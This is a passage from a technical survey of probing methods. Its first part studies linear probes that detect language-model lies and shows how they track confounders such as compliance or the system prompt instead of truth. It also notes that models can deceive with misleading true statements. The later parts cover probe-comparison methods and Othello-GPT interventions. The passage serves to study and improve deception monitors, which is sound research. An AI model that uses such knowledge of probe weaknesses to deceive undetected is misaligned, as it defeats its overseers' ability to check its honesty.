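The first rival variable is the system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before the user's first message. In many data sets, this prompt tells the model to be honest for one set of replies and to deceive for the other, so the prompt alone is enough to predict the label. The second is likelihood, because developers train language models to give honest answers, and true replies therefore tend to be more probable than false ones.

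That training also ties truth to compliance, because lying goes against what the model has learned to do. In some probe data the link is more direct. One of the eight probes trains on replies to a request to state a fact, so every false reply fails to do what the user asked. The last rival is the belief of the character the model is playing. That character is usually the ordinary assistant, whose beliefs match the model's best knowledge, so the data can't show which of the two a probe reads.

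To separate the candidate variables, von Klinski and colleagues had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict known facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They wrote yes/no questions on which the character and the facts disagree, and each model answered once as the character and once as the ordinary assistant. A language model filtered the replies and one of the researchers reviewed them, leaving 1,486 questions. With two replies per question from each of the three models, the dataset has 8,916 responses.

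They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user can be misled either way. One could instead want a detector not to flag a sincere flat-earther. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some language models can also reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that detects only falsehood would miss these.

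In the models' original responses, the label can still be inferred from the system prompt, because every lie follows a character prompt and every honest reply follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both replies to each question after the same character prompt, so that the system prompt no longer distinguishes them. In this shared-persona test, the true reply is usually the less likely of the two, and it goes against both the prompt and the character's beliefs.

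They then built three smaller data sets, each of which reverses one rival.

- For likelihood, the model plays a quiz that gives points for wrong answers, and most of the earlier answers in the conversation are wrong. In all 100 pairs, the model gave the wrong next answer a higher probability than the right one.
- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character who privately thinks, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree. The false reply matches the character's belief.
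- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, say, and the right answer comes in round ones while the wrong answer follows the format. This set has 400 examples, and the other two have 200 each.

The table shows AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe always ranks true replies above false ones and 0 means it always ranks them below. The eight earlier probes take up nine rows because the probe trained on plain statements has two versions.

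| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| the same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| true facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| true facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
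| role-play with a motive to lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| answers to "Did you lie?" after a reply | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
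| new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the original prompts, six of the nine earlier versions score between 0.86 and 0.94. With a shared persona, the "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than chance. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changes. It couldn't learn to use the system prompt, which was the same for both replies, but it could still learn to track compliance, and it scores 0.03 on the compliance test.

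Eight of the nine probes rank replies mostly the wrong way round when truth and compliance conflict. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe is an exception only because its developers reversed its direction, which had worked better in their tests. With the original direction restored, each AUROC becomes one minus the value in the table, so the probe scores 0.80 on the original prompts and 0.04 with compliance reversed, much like the others.

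The compliance set doesn't isolate compliance perfectly, because a reply in the requested format is presumably also a more likely reply. However, likelihood can't explain the results for several probes. The "Did you lie?" probe and the one trained on statements as chat replies both get a perfect score when likelihood is reversed, but get 0.14 and 0.11, respectively, when compliance is reversed.

The pattern for compliance is less uniform on the other two models. Seven of the nine versions score below 0.5 on Gemma 3 27B, but only four do on Gemma 4 31B, so the nearly total reversal is specific to Llama. The drops with a shared persona recur on both Gemma models, and many are larger than on Llama.

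### Training on the disagreement cases

The last row of the table is a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained themselves. Like the earlier statement probe, it uses affirmative and negated statements written as chat replies, but it adds questions whose system prompt orders a wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, and "Yes" is labelled honest because it is correct. On these questions, the model gives the obedient but false answer more than 99 per cent of the probability it assigns to the two answers, so the true answer is both disobedient and unlikely.

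Von Klinski and colleagues changed the original statement probe one step at a time to find which change improved it. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.90 on the original prompts, but only from 0.07 to 0.16 on the prompts with compliance reversed. Presenting the statements as chat replies didn't help on the reversed prompts either. The AUROC on those prompts reached 1.00 only after the training data included the questions in which the model is told to answer wrongly. The change of position had made the activations easier to read, but the probe still ranked obedient lies above disobedient truths until its training data contained both.

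The perfect compliance score is partly a result of the design, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, because the training data break that correlation. The score still requires some transfer, since the probe trained on orders to say "Yes" or "No" and the test uses rules about brackets. The reversed persona beliefs are a better test, because no character in the training data has private beliefs. The shared-persona results are also good evidence, at 0.98 on Llama, 0.90 on Gemma 3 and 0.99 on Gemma 4. The probe did worst on fictional worlds. On Gemma 3 with a shared persona, it scored 0.69 for a British wizard from the Harry Potter books.

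Some earlier probes outscored the new probe on the Gemma models. With the original prompts, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.00 on Gemma 4, against 0.96 for the new probe. With a shared persona, the only earlier probe to do better was the one trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, which scored 0.93 on Gemma 3, against 0.90 for the new probe. Across all three models, though, the new probe was the only one whose average over the characters never fell below 0.90, with either the original prompts or a shared persona.

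### When no natural input separates the candidates

Models that follow the rules in their prompt rarely give a true reply that breaks those rules. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore wrote such a reply into the conversation, as though the model had produced it, and recorded the activations. Researchers can also produce a missing combination of variables by rewriting inputs, as Devbunova did, or by using examples earlier in a conversation to make an unlikely answer likely.

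The activations in such cases may be unusual only because the model would not have written the text. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt. The model still didn't give one of the two replies under that prompt, but likelihood and compliance now favour the true one. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 here, compared with 0.33 after the character prompt, and the average over all ten rows was 0.80, compared with 0.68. So inserted text alone doesn't explain the failures, and it also matters which reply the rival variables favour.

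Labelled data can't separate some pairs of variables. Levinstein and Herrmann list variables that a truth probe might detect instead of truth, including "true and verifiable" and "accepted by the scientific community". To separate "true" from "true and verifiable", you would need true statements that nobody can verify, and you couldn't label those. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that refining the training data can rule out some of the variables on their list but not all, because at some point people can no longer label the statements correctly. In such cases a researcher can only report that the probe detects one of several variables, or look for evidence other than labels.

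### Rivals that nobody listed

A test of this kind can rule out only the rival variables that someone thought to include. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores 1.00 on the original prompts, 1.00 with likelihood reversed, 1.00 with persona belief reversed and 0.99 with compliance reversed. But it scores 0.17 with a shared persona, so the other scores don't establish that it reads truth. None of the three rivals explains the 0.17 on its own, and von Klinski and colleagues suspect that there are others they haven't identified.

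The known rivals alone might also be enough to make the probe fail if they act together. Suppose a probe gives truth a weight of 1 and each of three rivals a weight of 0.4. If one rival disagrees with truth and the other two are neutral, a true reply scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the probe gets it right. In the shared-persona test, all three disagree with truth at once, so a true reply scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the probe gets it wrong. Testing each rival separately would miss this. But truth and three yes/no rivals have 16 combinations, and truth and ten rivals have 2,048, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

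Automatic searches find more candidate variables, but not all of them. The program by Ravuru and Srivastava looks for patterns in the text that a line of code can find, and a character's private belief would be hard to express that way. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that many more confounders exist than they found, and that their own probe might fail when one of the others changes.

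## Comparing probes fitted to rival encodings

Cases where the candidate variables disagree show which one an existing probe follows. Researchers can also fit a separate probe for each variable and compare their performance. Nanda and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT, where a linear probe for mine/yours beat a linear probe for colour by about 25 points. If the comparison is fair, this method can separate variables like colour and ownership, which a third variable links, but it can't separate two names for the same labels, because their probes must perform equally well.

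### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, the two probes differ only in their labels. They are the same type of probe and get the same activations, examples and amount of training. The best layer may differ between encodings, so a researcher can choose a layer for each, using games that are not in the final test.

The split between training and test data also affects a probe's score. Two successive positions in an Othello game differ by one new disc and a few flipped ones. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a flexible probe can score well by memorizing near-copies of the test positions. Putting each game entirely in one set prevents this.

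The type of probe also has to match. The best nonlinear colour probe scored 98.7 per cent and the best linear mine/yours probe 99.6. These probes differ in both labels and type, so the one-point gap between their scores means little. The scores do suggest that a simpler probe is enough for mine/yours.

Each probe's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value of its variable. Suppose variable A has the same value in 90 per cent of the examples, while variable B is split evenly between two values. Always guessing the most common value would score 90 per cent on A and 50 per cent on B. If a probe for A scores 92 per cent and a probe for B scores 85, the first has gained 2 of a possible 10 points over guessing, and the second 35 of a possible 50.

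The encoding that does better in such a comparison is easier to read from those activations with that type of probe. This doesn't show that the network uses the encoding, because the comparison doesn't involve the network's output.

### Control tasks

To measure selectivity, researchers need a control task, which supplies the random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. They then computed

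selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers and about as accurate on real tags. On the harder task of predicting which words in a sentence depend on which, probes with hidden layers were more accurate. Redesigning these probes made them more selective but slightly less accurate, though dropout, the most popular way to limit them, often didn't help.

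When a rival variable exists, high selectivity is weaker evidence that the activations encode a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests. A rain probe that reads umbrellas is not memorising anything, so it would be as selective as one that reads rain. Selectivity is also little help in ranking two encodings read by the same type of probe, because the control labels have nearly the same form for both and the researcher subtracts nearly the same number from each score. It helps more when the probes differ, as with a nonlinear colour probe and a linear mine/yours probe.

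Pimentel and colleagues criticise the control task because it gives each word only one tag, even a word like "love" that is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Unlike in the real task, the best probe for the control therefore just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for words it hasn't seen.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) includes a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the worst probe by selectivity, but the team's other results suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that activations can't contain anything useful for a random task. An activation that identifies its word already has what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag.

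Researchers can also design a control to test a particular rival. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes read activations from a language model's written reasoning and predict whether copying an activation into another run will succeed. Copies from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The team shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. This preserves each position's success rate, so a control probe can learn only from position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

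The same design would work for Othello. An experimenter could shuffle the colour labels among discs on the same square, at the same move number and placed by the same player. Knowing who placed a disc would then predict its label as well as before, but knowing whether it had been flipped would no longer add anything.

### Description length

Probes fitted to two encodings may reach the same accuracy even though one needs many more examples to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that captures this difference. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the activations. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs.

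In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block has no probe to help it. For each later block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far. The total, as in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), is

L = t₁ log₂ C − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels in block i + 1 | activations, probe trained on blocks 1 to i)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and C the number of possible labels.

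For example, take 800 yes/no labels in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits. One probe then needs an average of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 bits per label in the remaining blocks, or 20 bits per block, for a total of 160. Another needs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05 bits per label, for a total of 330. Both probes predict equally well by the last block, but the second needed more labels to reach that level.

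A second version, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to describe the labels. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Blier and Ollivier showed in 2018 that this version often overestimates the code length and that the online code gives a much tighter estimate.

Voita and Titov present description length as less sensitive than selectivity to the probe's settings. They tested it on a multilayer probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity at its default settings. The measure still depends on the type of probe, and a variable could have a short code because the network encodes a correlated variable.

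### Conditional probing

Description length doesn't separate what the network has worked out from what its input gives away. Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh, Liang and Manning introduced in 2021, tackles that problem. They wanted to know what the deeper layers of a language model add to its first layer, which represents each word without its context. They trained one probe on the baseline B and another on B joined to the deeper activation H. The measure is

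I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

where H_V is the lowest reachable loss, as in the definition of usable information.

Comparing separate probes on B and H would penalise H for discarding something that B contains, even if H adds something new. Fitting one probe to B and H together avoids this. With this approach, Hewitt and colleagues found that deeper layers added more than separate comparisons had suggested.

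### Floors and ceilings

Pranjal Garg, whose *How High Is 0.6?* re-scores several well-known probing results, places each score between two reference points. Let T be the variable, O some simple information chosen in advance, and I the network's full input. The floor is the share of T's variance that the best possible predictor could explain from O alone:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance left in T once you know O. The ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O, and the gap between the two is the headroom. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

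U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categorical variables, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. When the headroom is near zero, a probe can't show that the network computed anything beyond O. This happens with the corner squares in Othello, where whoever places a disc keeps it, so a perfect score on them doesn't indicate whether the network tracks flips. The headroom can also vanish because the input contains little information about T, which lowers the ceiling to the level of the floor.

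A comparison across data sets needs the ceiling as well as the floor. Garg trained small transformers to combine simulated studies whose results varied because of both measurement noise and real differences between the studies. The models had to infer the size of the real differences. When Garg made the measurements noisier, the data became less informative, but the model still extracted about the same share of the information that remained. A probe's score for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the headroom recovered therefore went from 78 to 82 per cent. The gain from conditional probing halved, which by itself would have wrongly suggested that the representation had got worse.

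### Othello re-scored

For Othello, Garg used the network that Li and colleagues released and 1,000 new random games, split by game. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Always answering "empty" scores 0.46.

Garg built three floors from increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which accounts for flips. The first uses only the square and the move number. The second adds whether either player recently played on the square and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds who placed the disc and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc. The table gives each floor and the share of the headroom each probe recovers, with the probe's accuracy in the heading.

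| Floor features | Floor, colour | Linear colour probe (0.745) | Nonlinear colour probe (0.892) | Floor, mine/yours | Linear mine/yours probe (0.986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 0.62 | 96% |
| plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 0.66 | 96% |
| plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear colour probe is less accurate than a predictor that uses only who placed each disc and nothing from the network, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the board. The linear mine/yours probe recovers 92 per cent of what the flips add beyond who placed each disc. With mine/yours labels, a nonlinear probe scores 0.985, no better than the linear one.

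The third floor in the table comes from a decoder that can combine features nonlinearly, which is a harsh standard for a linear probe. With linear decoders throughout, the floors are 0.76 for colour and 0.80 for mine/yours. The linear colour probe still scores slightly below its floor, but its normalised score rises from −0.30 to −0.07. Even that score may be too high, because the features record who placed a disc relative to the player to move, which suits a linear decoder for mine/yours better than one for colour. Recording the placer as Black or White would probably raise the colour floor.

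Conditional probing leads to the same conclusion. In the next table, every probe is linear and the baseline is the third set of features.

| The probe reads | Colour | Mine/yours |
|---|---|---|
| the baseline features | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| the activation | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| both | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| gain from adding the activation | −0.001 | 0.180 |

A linear probe for colour gains nothing from the 512-number activation in the middle of the network. You would expect this if the activation encodes ownership, because a linear probe can't convert ownership into colour.

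The nonlinear probes also illustrate the idea behind description length. Garg trained them on only about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than in the original work. The colour probe reached 0.89, compared with 98.7 per cent in the original, while the mine/yours probe already reached 0.985. The probes in the two studies differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with colour needing more examples to learn. Garg notes that the small training set makes all these accuracies lower bounds, so the 45 per cent for the nonlinear colour probe is probably too low.

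### Places, truth and users

Garg applied the same method to three results from language models, computing the floors from the text alone. This doesn't require the network, so anyone can do it for a published result whose inputs, labels and splits are available.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of people and events from the activations of Llama-2. Garg's floor is a baseline that predicts these locations and dates from short runs of letters in the name. These letters can be informative because a name like "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. The scores in the table are shares of variance explained, and the last column assumes a ceiling of 1.

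| Data set | Floor | Probe, 7B / 70B model | Headroom recovered, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| world places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

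The results for world and US places hold up well. For New York City, the smaller model's score is below the floor and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error, 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but a larger model may just make better use of borough names and numbers in the text. Their own test supports this explanation, since probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

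Garg re-scored Marks and Tegmark's truth probes and compared them with a baseline that uses only wording. The baseline is near chance on most of their data sets, but it reaches 0.97 to 0.99 on the two made up of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A probe trained on those two could learn that a sentence starting with "ninety" tends to be true when it says "larger", so its scores within them show little about whether it found truth. Transfer to other data is better evidence, because a baseline trained on the number comparisons gets 0.49 on Spanish translations, where the probes get 0.97.

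Some transfers look worse, such as training on only affirmative statements about cities and testing on their negations. The floor there is 0.35, below chance, because a decoder that has memorised which city goes with which country gets the negated versions wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scores 0.75 and the 70-billion one 0.37, so the larger model's probe does no better than a decoder given the words. Garg doesn't normalise these scores, since the formula makes little sense when the floor is well below chance.

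In the third result, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 0.94 to 0.98 accurate. A classifier that uses only the words of the conversation scores 0.92 to 0.98, and all four probe scores lie within its margin of error. A second set of probes, meant to steer the model, scores slightly below the classifier.

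The classifier does as well when it sees only the user's messages. But language models played the users in these conversations, and a classifier trained on users played by GPT-3.5 scores only 0.76 to 0.90 on users played by Llama-2-Chat. Some of the cues therefore come from the writing style of the model playing the user. The chatbot may well form a picture of its user, but we can't tell from the scores, because the conversations were written to reveal the user's traits.

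Garg states several limits. A normalised score depends on the choice of O. The linear colour probe, for example, recovers 33 per cent of the headroom above one floor and a negative share above another. For language models, nobody can estimate the ceiling, and setting it to 1 can only lower a positive score. The floors may also be too low, since a stronger decoder might raise them, and a floor that is too low raises the score. These two errors needn't cancel. When the headroom is only a few points, as with the user traits, small differences change the score greatly, so comparing the raw numbers is safer. In Othello, a floor that estimated flips by rules of thumb would be higher than the third one and would lower the 92 per cent score. The method also doesn't test whether the network uses what the probe reads.

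### Removing a probe's directions

An accurate probe doesn't rule out a second copy of the board elsewhere in the activation. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested for one in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained linear mine/yours probes for each square on activations at the end of layer 5, using 50,000 games, and got 99.4 per cent right on 10,000 others. A probe with three labels depends on only two directions in the activation, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change its prediction. They removed the activation's components along those two directions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33 per cent, which they call random, and they concluded that the representation is unique.

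The drop is strong evidence that the layer has no second copy that a linear probe could read equally well from other directions. But the 33 per cent is oddly low. A probe that always answered "empty" would get close to half the squares right, and Garg's simplest baseline, which uses only the square and the move number, reaches 0.62. The rest of the activation should still indicate roughly how full the board is, so a properly fitted probe ought to beat 33 per cent. Perhaps the measure weights the three labels equally, or the new probe trained badly. The drop is large enough that the result still stands, but the low figure makes it hard to say how much information remained.

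The test also can't detect a copy of the board stored as colour. Suppose an activation holds ownership M, turn P and colour C along separate axes, and a linear probe for ownership reads M. If you remove M, the activation still determines ownership, because M = C × P, but a new linear probe would fail because it can't compute that product well. The ownership representation would then look unique even though the activation still held the whole board as colour. The poor scores of linear colour probes are evidence against a linear copy of this kind, but neither test would detect a nonlinear copy or one at another layer.

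### A third way to write the board

The mine/yours probe for a whole board has 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that builds these directions from shared parts. It learns a vector r_s for each square, a vector f_c for each possible content (mine, yours or empty) and a linear map that turns the activation h into a table of numbers B(h). The score for content c on square s is

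r_sᵀ B(h) f_c

For fixed r_s and f_c, this is still a weighted sum of the activation's components. Each such probe is therefore a linear probe whose directions must follow a pattern, so it can't decode anything that an ordinary linear probe can't.

With 52 numbers per square vector and two per content vector, however, the probe has only 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, and still gets 99 per cent right. Compressing the linear probe to a similar size by a standard method that ignores squares and contents lowers its accuracy to 85 per cent, so the 192 directions do have a common structure. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, since about 60 per cent of each square's nearest neighbours among them are its neighbours on the board. That share was lower when Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with random codes for the same boards.

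The parts are not unique, because doubling every square vector and halving the linear map leaves every score the same. With 64 numbers per square vector, the probe is the linear probe written another way. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only that Othello-GPT's linear directions can be factored like this, not that the model stores squares and contents separately.

### Is the linearly readable encoding the network's own?

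Many researchers would take the Othello comparison as showing that the network itself represents discs as mine or yours, because a weighted sum can read that encoding. The main argument, as for linear probes generally, is that later neurons also start with weighted sums. Any of these neurons can respond to whether a disc is mine, but none can respond to a square's colour on odd and even moves alike unless the activation holds a unit that has already combined ownership with turn. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks come to represent features linearly, since each neuron can then pick out whichever features are useful.

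They also found evidence in the weights. When a player fills a square, the first layer's attention heads write a signal that points almost opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. This is good evidence that linear probes find directions the network writes to, but it doesn't favour the mine/yours encoding over its rival, because both treat empty squares the same way.

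The same caution applies to results from individual neurons. Singh and colleagues described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly accurately with short decision trees, whose inputs were the state of each square (mine, yours or empty), the latest move and the flipped discs. They didn't fit trees to colour and turn, so we can't tell how much worse those would do. A tree that first split on whose turn it is could express the same rules in colours, but it would have to repeat them for each player.

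One objection to this argument is that the winner depends on the type of probe. If a probe can use one set of weights for odd moves and another for even moves, colour and mine/yours score exactly the same, because within each half they are two names for the same labels. Such a probe is barely more complicated than a linear one. Othello-GPT receives each move's position in the sequence and could make the same distinction, so a single weighted sum isn't obviously the right standard for what is simple for the network.

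Two rival encodings can also both be linearly readable. One extra unit that combines ownership and turn is enough to make colour a weighted sum of activations as well. Probes for the two encodings would then score about the same, so comparing them would not show which encoding, if either, the rest of the network relies on.

Even when only one of the rival variables can be read linearly, that doesn't identify the variables the network works with. If a probe can read ownership and turn as weighted sums of the activations, it can read their sum or difference the same way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. You could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second may be more natural because the force depends on the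 square.

In Othello-GPT, the comparison is strong evidence that later neurons don't read colour directly, but weaker evidence that they read "mine" and "yours" rather than some other combination of the same directions.

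## Interventions that give different results for each candidate

Othello-GPT's later neurons could read "mine" and "yours" with a weighted sum, but a probe's score doesn't show whether they do. To find out, you have to change the activation and see which moves the network then predicts. This can distinguish between two candidate variables only if they predict different outputs after the edit. If they predict the same new output, getting it shows that the network uses one of them, or something tied to them, but not which of these it uses.

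Before running any edits, you write down the output that each candidate predicts for each edit and keep only the edits for which the predictions differ. In Othello, the candidates predict the same output for many of the obvious edits.

### Three ways to edit an activation

The simplest edit is vector addition. You take a direction v that a probe found for some value of the variable, such as "this disc is mine", multiply it by a number α that sets the strength, and add it to the activation x:

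x′ = x + αv

The network then continues from x′ as usual. The direction doesn't determine how far to push, so researchers have to try several strengths. A weak push changes nothing, and a very strong one can leave the network unable to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones.

An interchange intervention uses values that the network itself produced, so there is no strength to choose. You run the network on a source input and store its activation at one layer and position. Then you run it on a base input, replace the activation at the matching place with the stored one, and let the network finish. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) describes such an experiment on a language model that picks moves on a game board, using 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. When the whole activation at layer 25 of 28 was copied from one board to the other, the model chose the copied board's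 best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when nothing was copied. Copying from an unrelated board changed the prediction in only 12 cases, so the content of the copied board mattered.

But a whole activation carries every variable in it, so this kind of swap can't separate two candidates. To swap one variable, you have to swap only the part of the activation that holds it. Suppose that part is a single direction a of length 1, and that b and s are the base and source activations. The edited activation is

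b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

where s·a is the weighted sum of s along a. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this form to study grammar. For example, if b = (3, 1), s = (−1, 5) and a = (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sums are 2.6 and 3.4. Adding 0.8 times a to b gives (3.48, 1.64). Its weighted sum along a is now 3.4, as in the source, while its coordinate at right angles to a is still −1.8, as in the base.

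The direction a can come from a probe, but distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from the outcomes of swaps. DAS starts with a candidate algorithm, written as a small program with named variables. You choose a variable, run the program on the source and note the variable's value. You then run the program on the base with that value put in, and its answer becomes the target. Next, you make the matching swap in the network along a. Training adjusts a to bring the network's answer closer to the target, leaving the network unchanged. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes how to repeat this many times to build a training set of base inputs, swaps and target answers.

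A variable may need several directions. DAS then learns a rotation of the activation, swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated version and rotates it back (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026). In the original method, the researcher has to choose k. Boundless DAS, introduced by Wu, Geiger and colleagues in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k as well.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new base and source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the program's. If the answers match for every pair tested, researchers call the program a causal abstraction of the network on those inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes causal abstraction as requiring that a change to a variable in the program predict what the matching change to the activation does.

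If two programs give the same target for every swap in the data, though, DAS can't separate them.

### Editing the Othello board

Li and colleagues tested their nonlinear colour probe by changing one square at a time, for example by making a white disc on E6 black. They used gradient descent to adjust the activation, rather than the network's weights, until the probe's output for that square was "black". Later layers partly undid the change because they bring in information from the unedited activations at earlier moves, so the team repeated the edit at the latest move after each layer, starting at the fourth. Starting earlier disturbed layers that had not yet computed the board state, and starting much later left too few layers to process the change.

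Each edit was scored by comparing the N legal moves on the edited board with the N moves that the network ranked highest. Every illegal move among the network's N and every legal move missing from them counted as an error. On 1,000 edited boards that legal play can reach, the network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 with no edit. Errors come in pairs, because each illegal move in the network's N displaces a legal one, so at most 6 of these boards in 100 had any errors. On 1,000 boards that legal play can't reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 with no edit.

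Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with vector addition. At each layer, they added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". They also tested erasing a disc. The table gives the average number of errors.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | Adding a vector from the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| change a disc's side | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
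| erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector worked as well as the more complicated method, and better for erasing discs. But erasing can't distinguish between colour and ownership, because "empty" means the same in both. Subtracting the "just flipped" direction from discs that the latest move had turned over reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. So the network uses that variable too, though this edit was less precise.

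The edits also worked after about move 30, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, even though the network may have a shortcut by then. From that point in the game, it often computes the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly.

Hazineh and colleagues took two moves that could follow the same position and edited the activation after one move to match what their probe associated with the board after the other. The edit made the output resemble that of the other move mainly when they applied it in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probe was at or near its most accurate there. In a network with only one layer, a linear probe could read the board, but editing the board representation didn't change the moves.

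### Why these edits fit both encodings

When Black is to move, "make this disc black" and "make this disc mine" describe the same change to the board, so they lead to the same legal moves. When White is to move, "make this disc black" is the same as "make this disc yours". A successful edit to a single position therefore shows that the network uses its representation of the board, but not which of the two encodings it uses.

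Testing Li's method on many positions doesn't show whether the network stores a disc's colour or its ownership, because the method should produce few errors either way. Suppose the activation stores ownership M (+1 for mine) and turn P (+1 for Black), and the probe computes colour as M × P. The slope of M × P with respect to M is P, so to make a disc black, gradient descent raises M on Black's turns and lowers it on White's. The probe's hidden layer adapts the edit to the turn, and the network ends up with the right board. If the activation stored colour directly, the method would raise colour on every turn and produce the same board.

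The slope of M × P with respect to P is M, so gradient descent could also change the turn, which would change the colour that the probe reads on all the other squares. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changing the other squares and found no clear benefit.

Nanda made the first edits with a linear probe, before the benchmark. Each edit reversed the sign of the layer 4 output's coordinate along the "my disc" direction for one square, and sometimes also scaled that coordinate up. In a handful of case studies, this made newly legal moves much more likely, though usually not quite as likely as moves that had been legal before. An illegal move typically has a log-probability of about −11 and a legal one about −2, and an edit might bring a newly legal move to −4.

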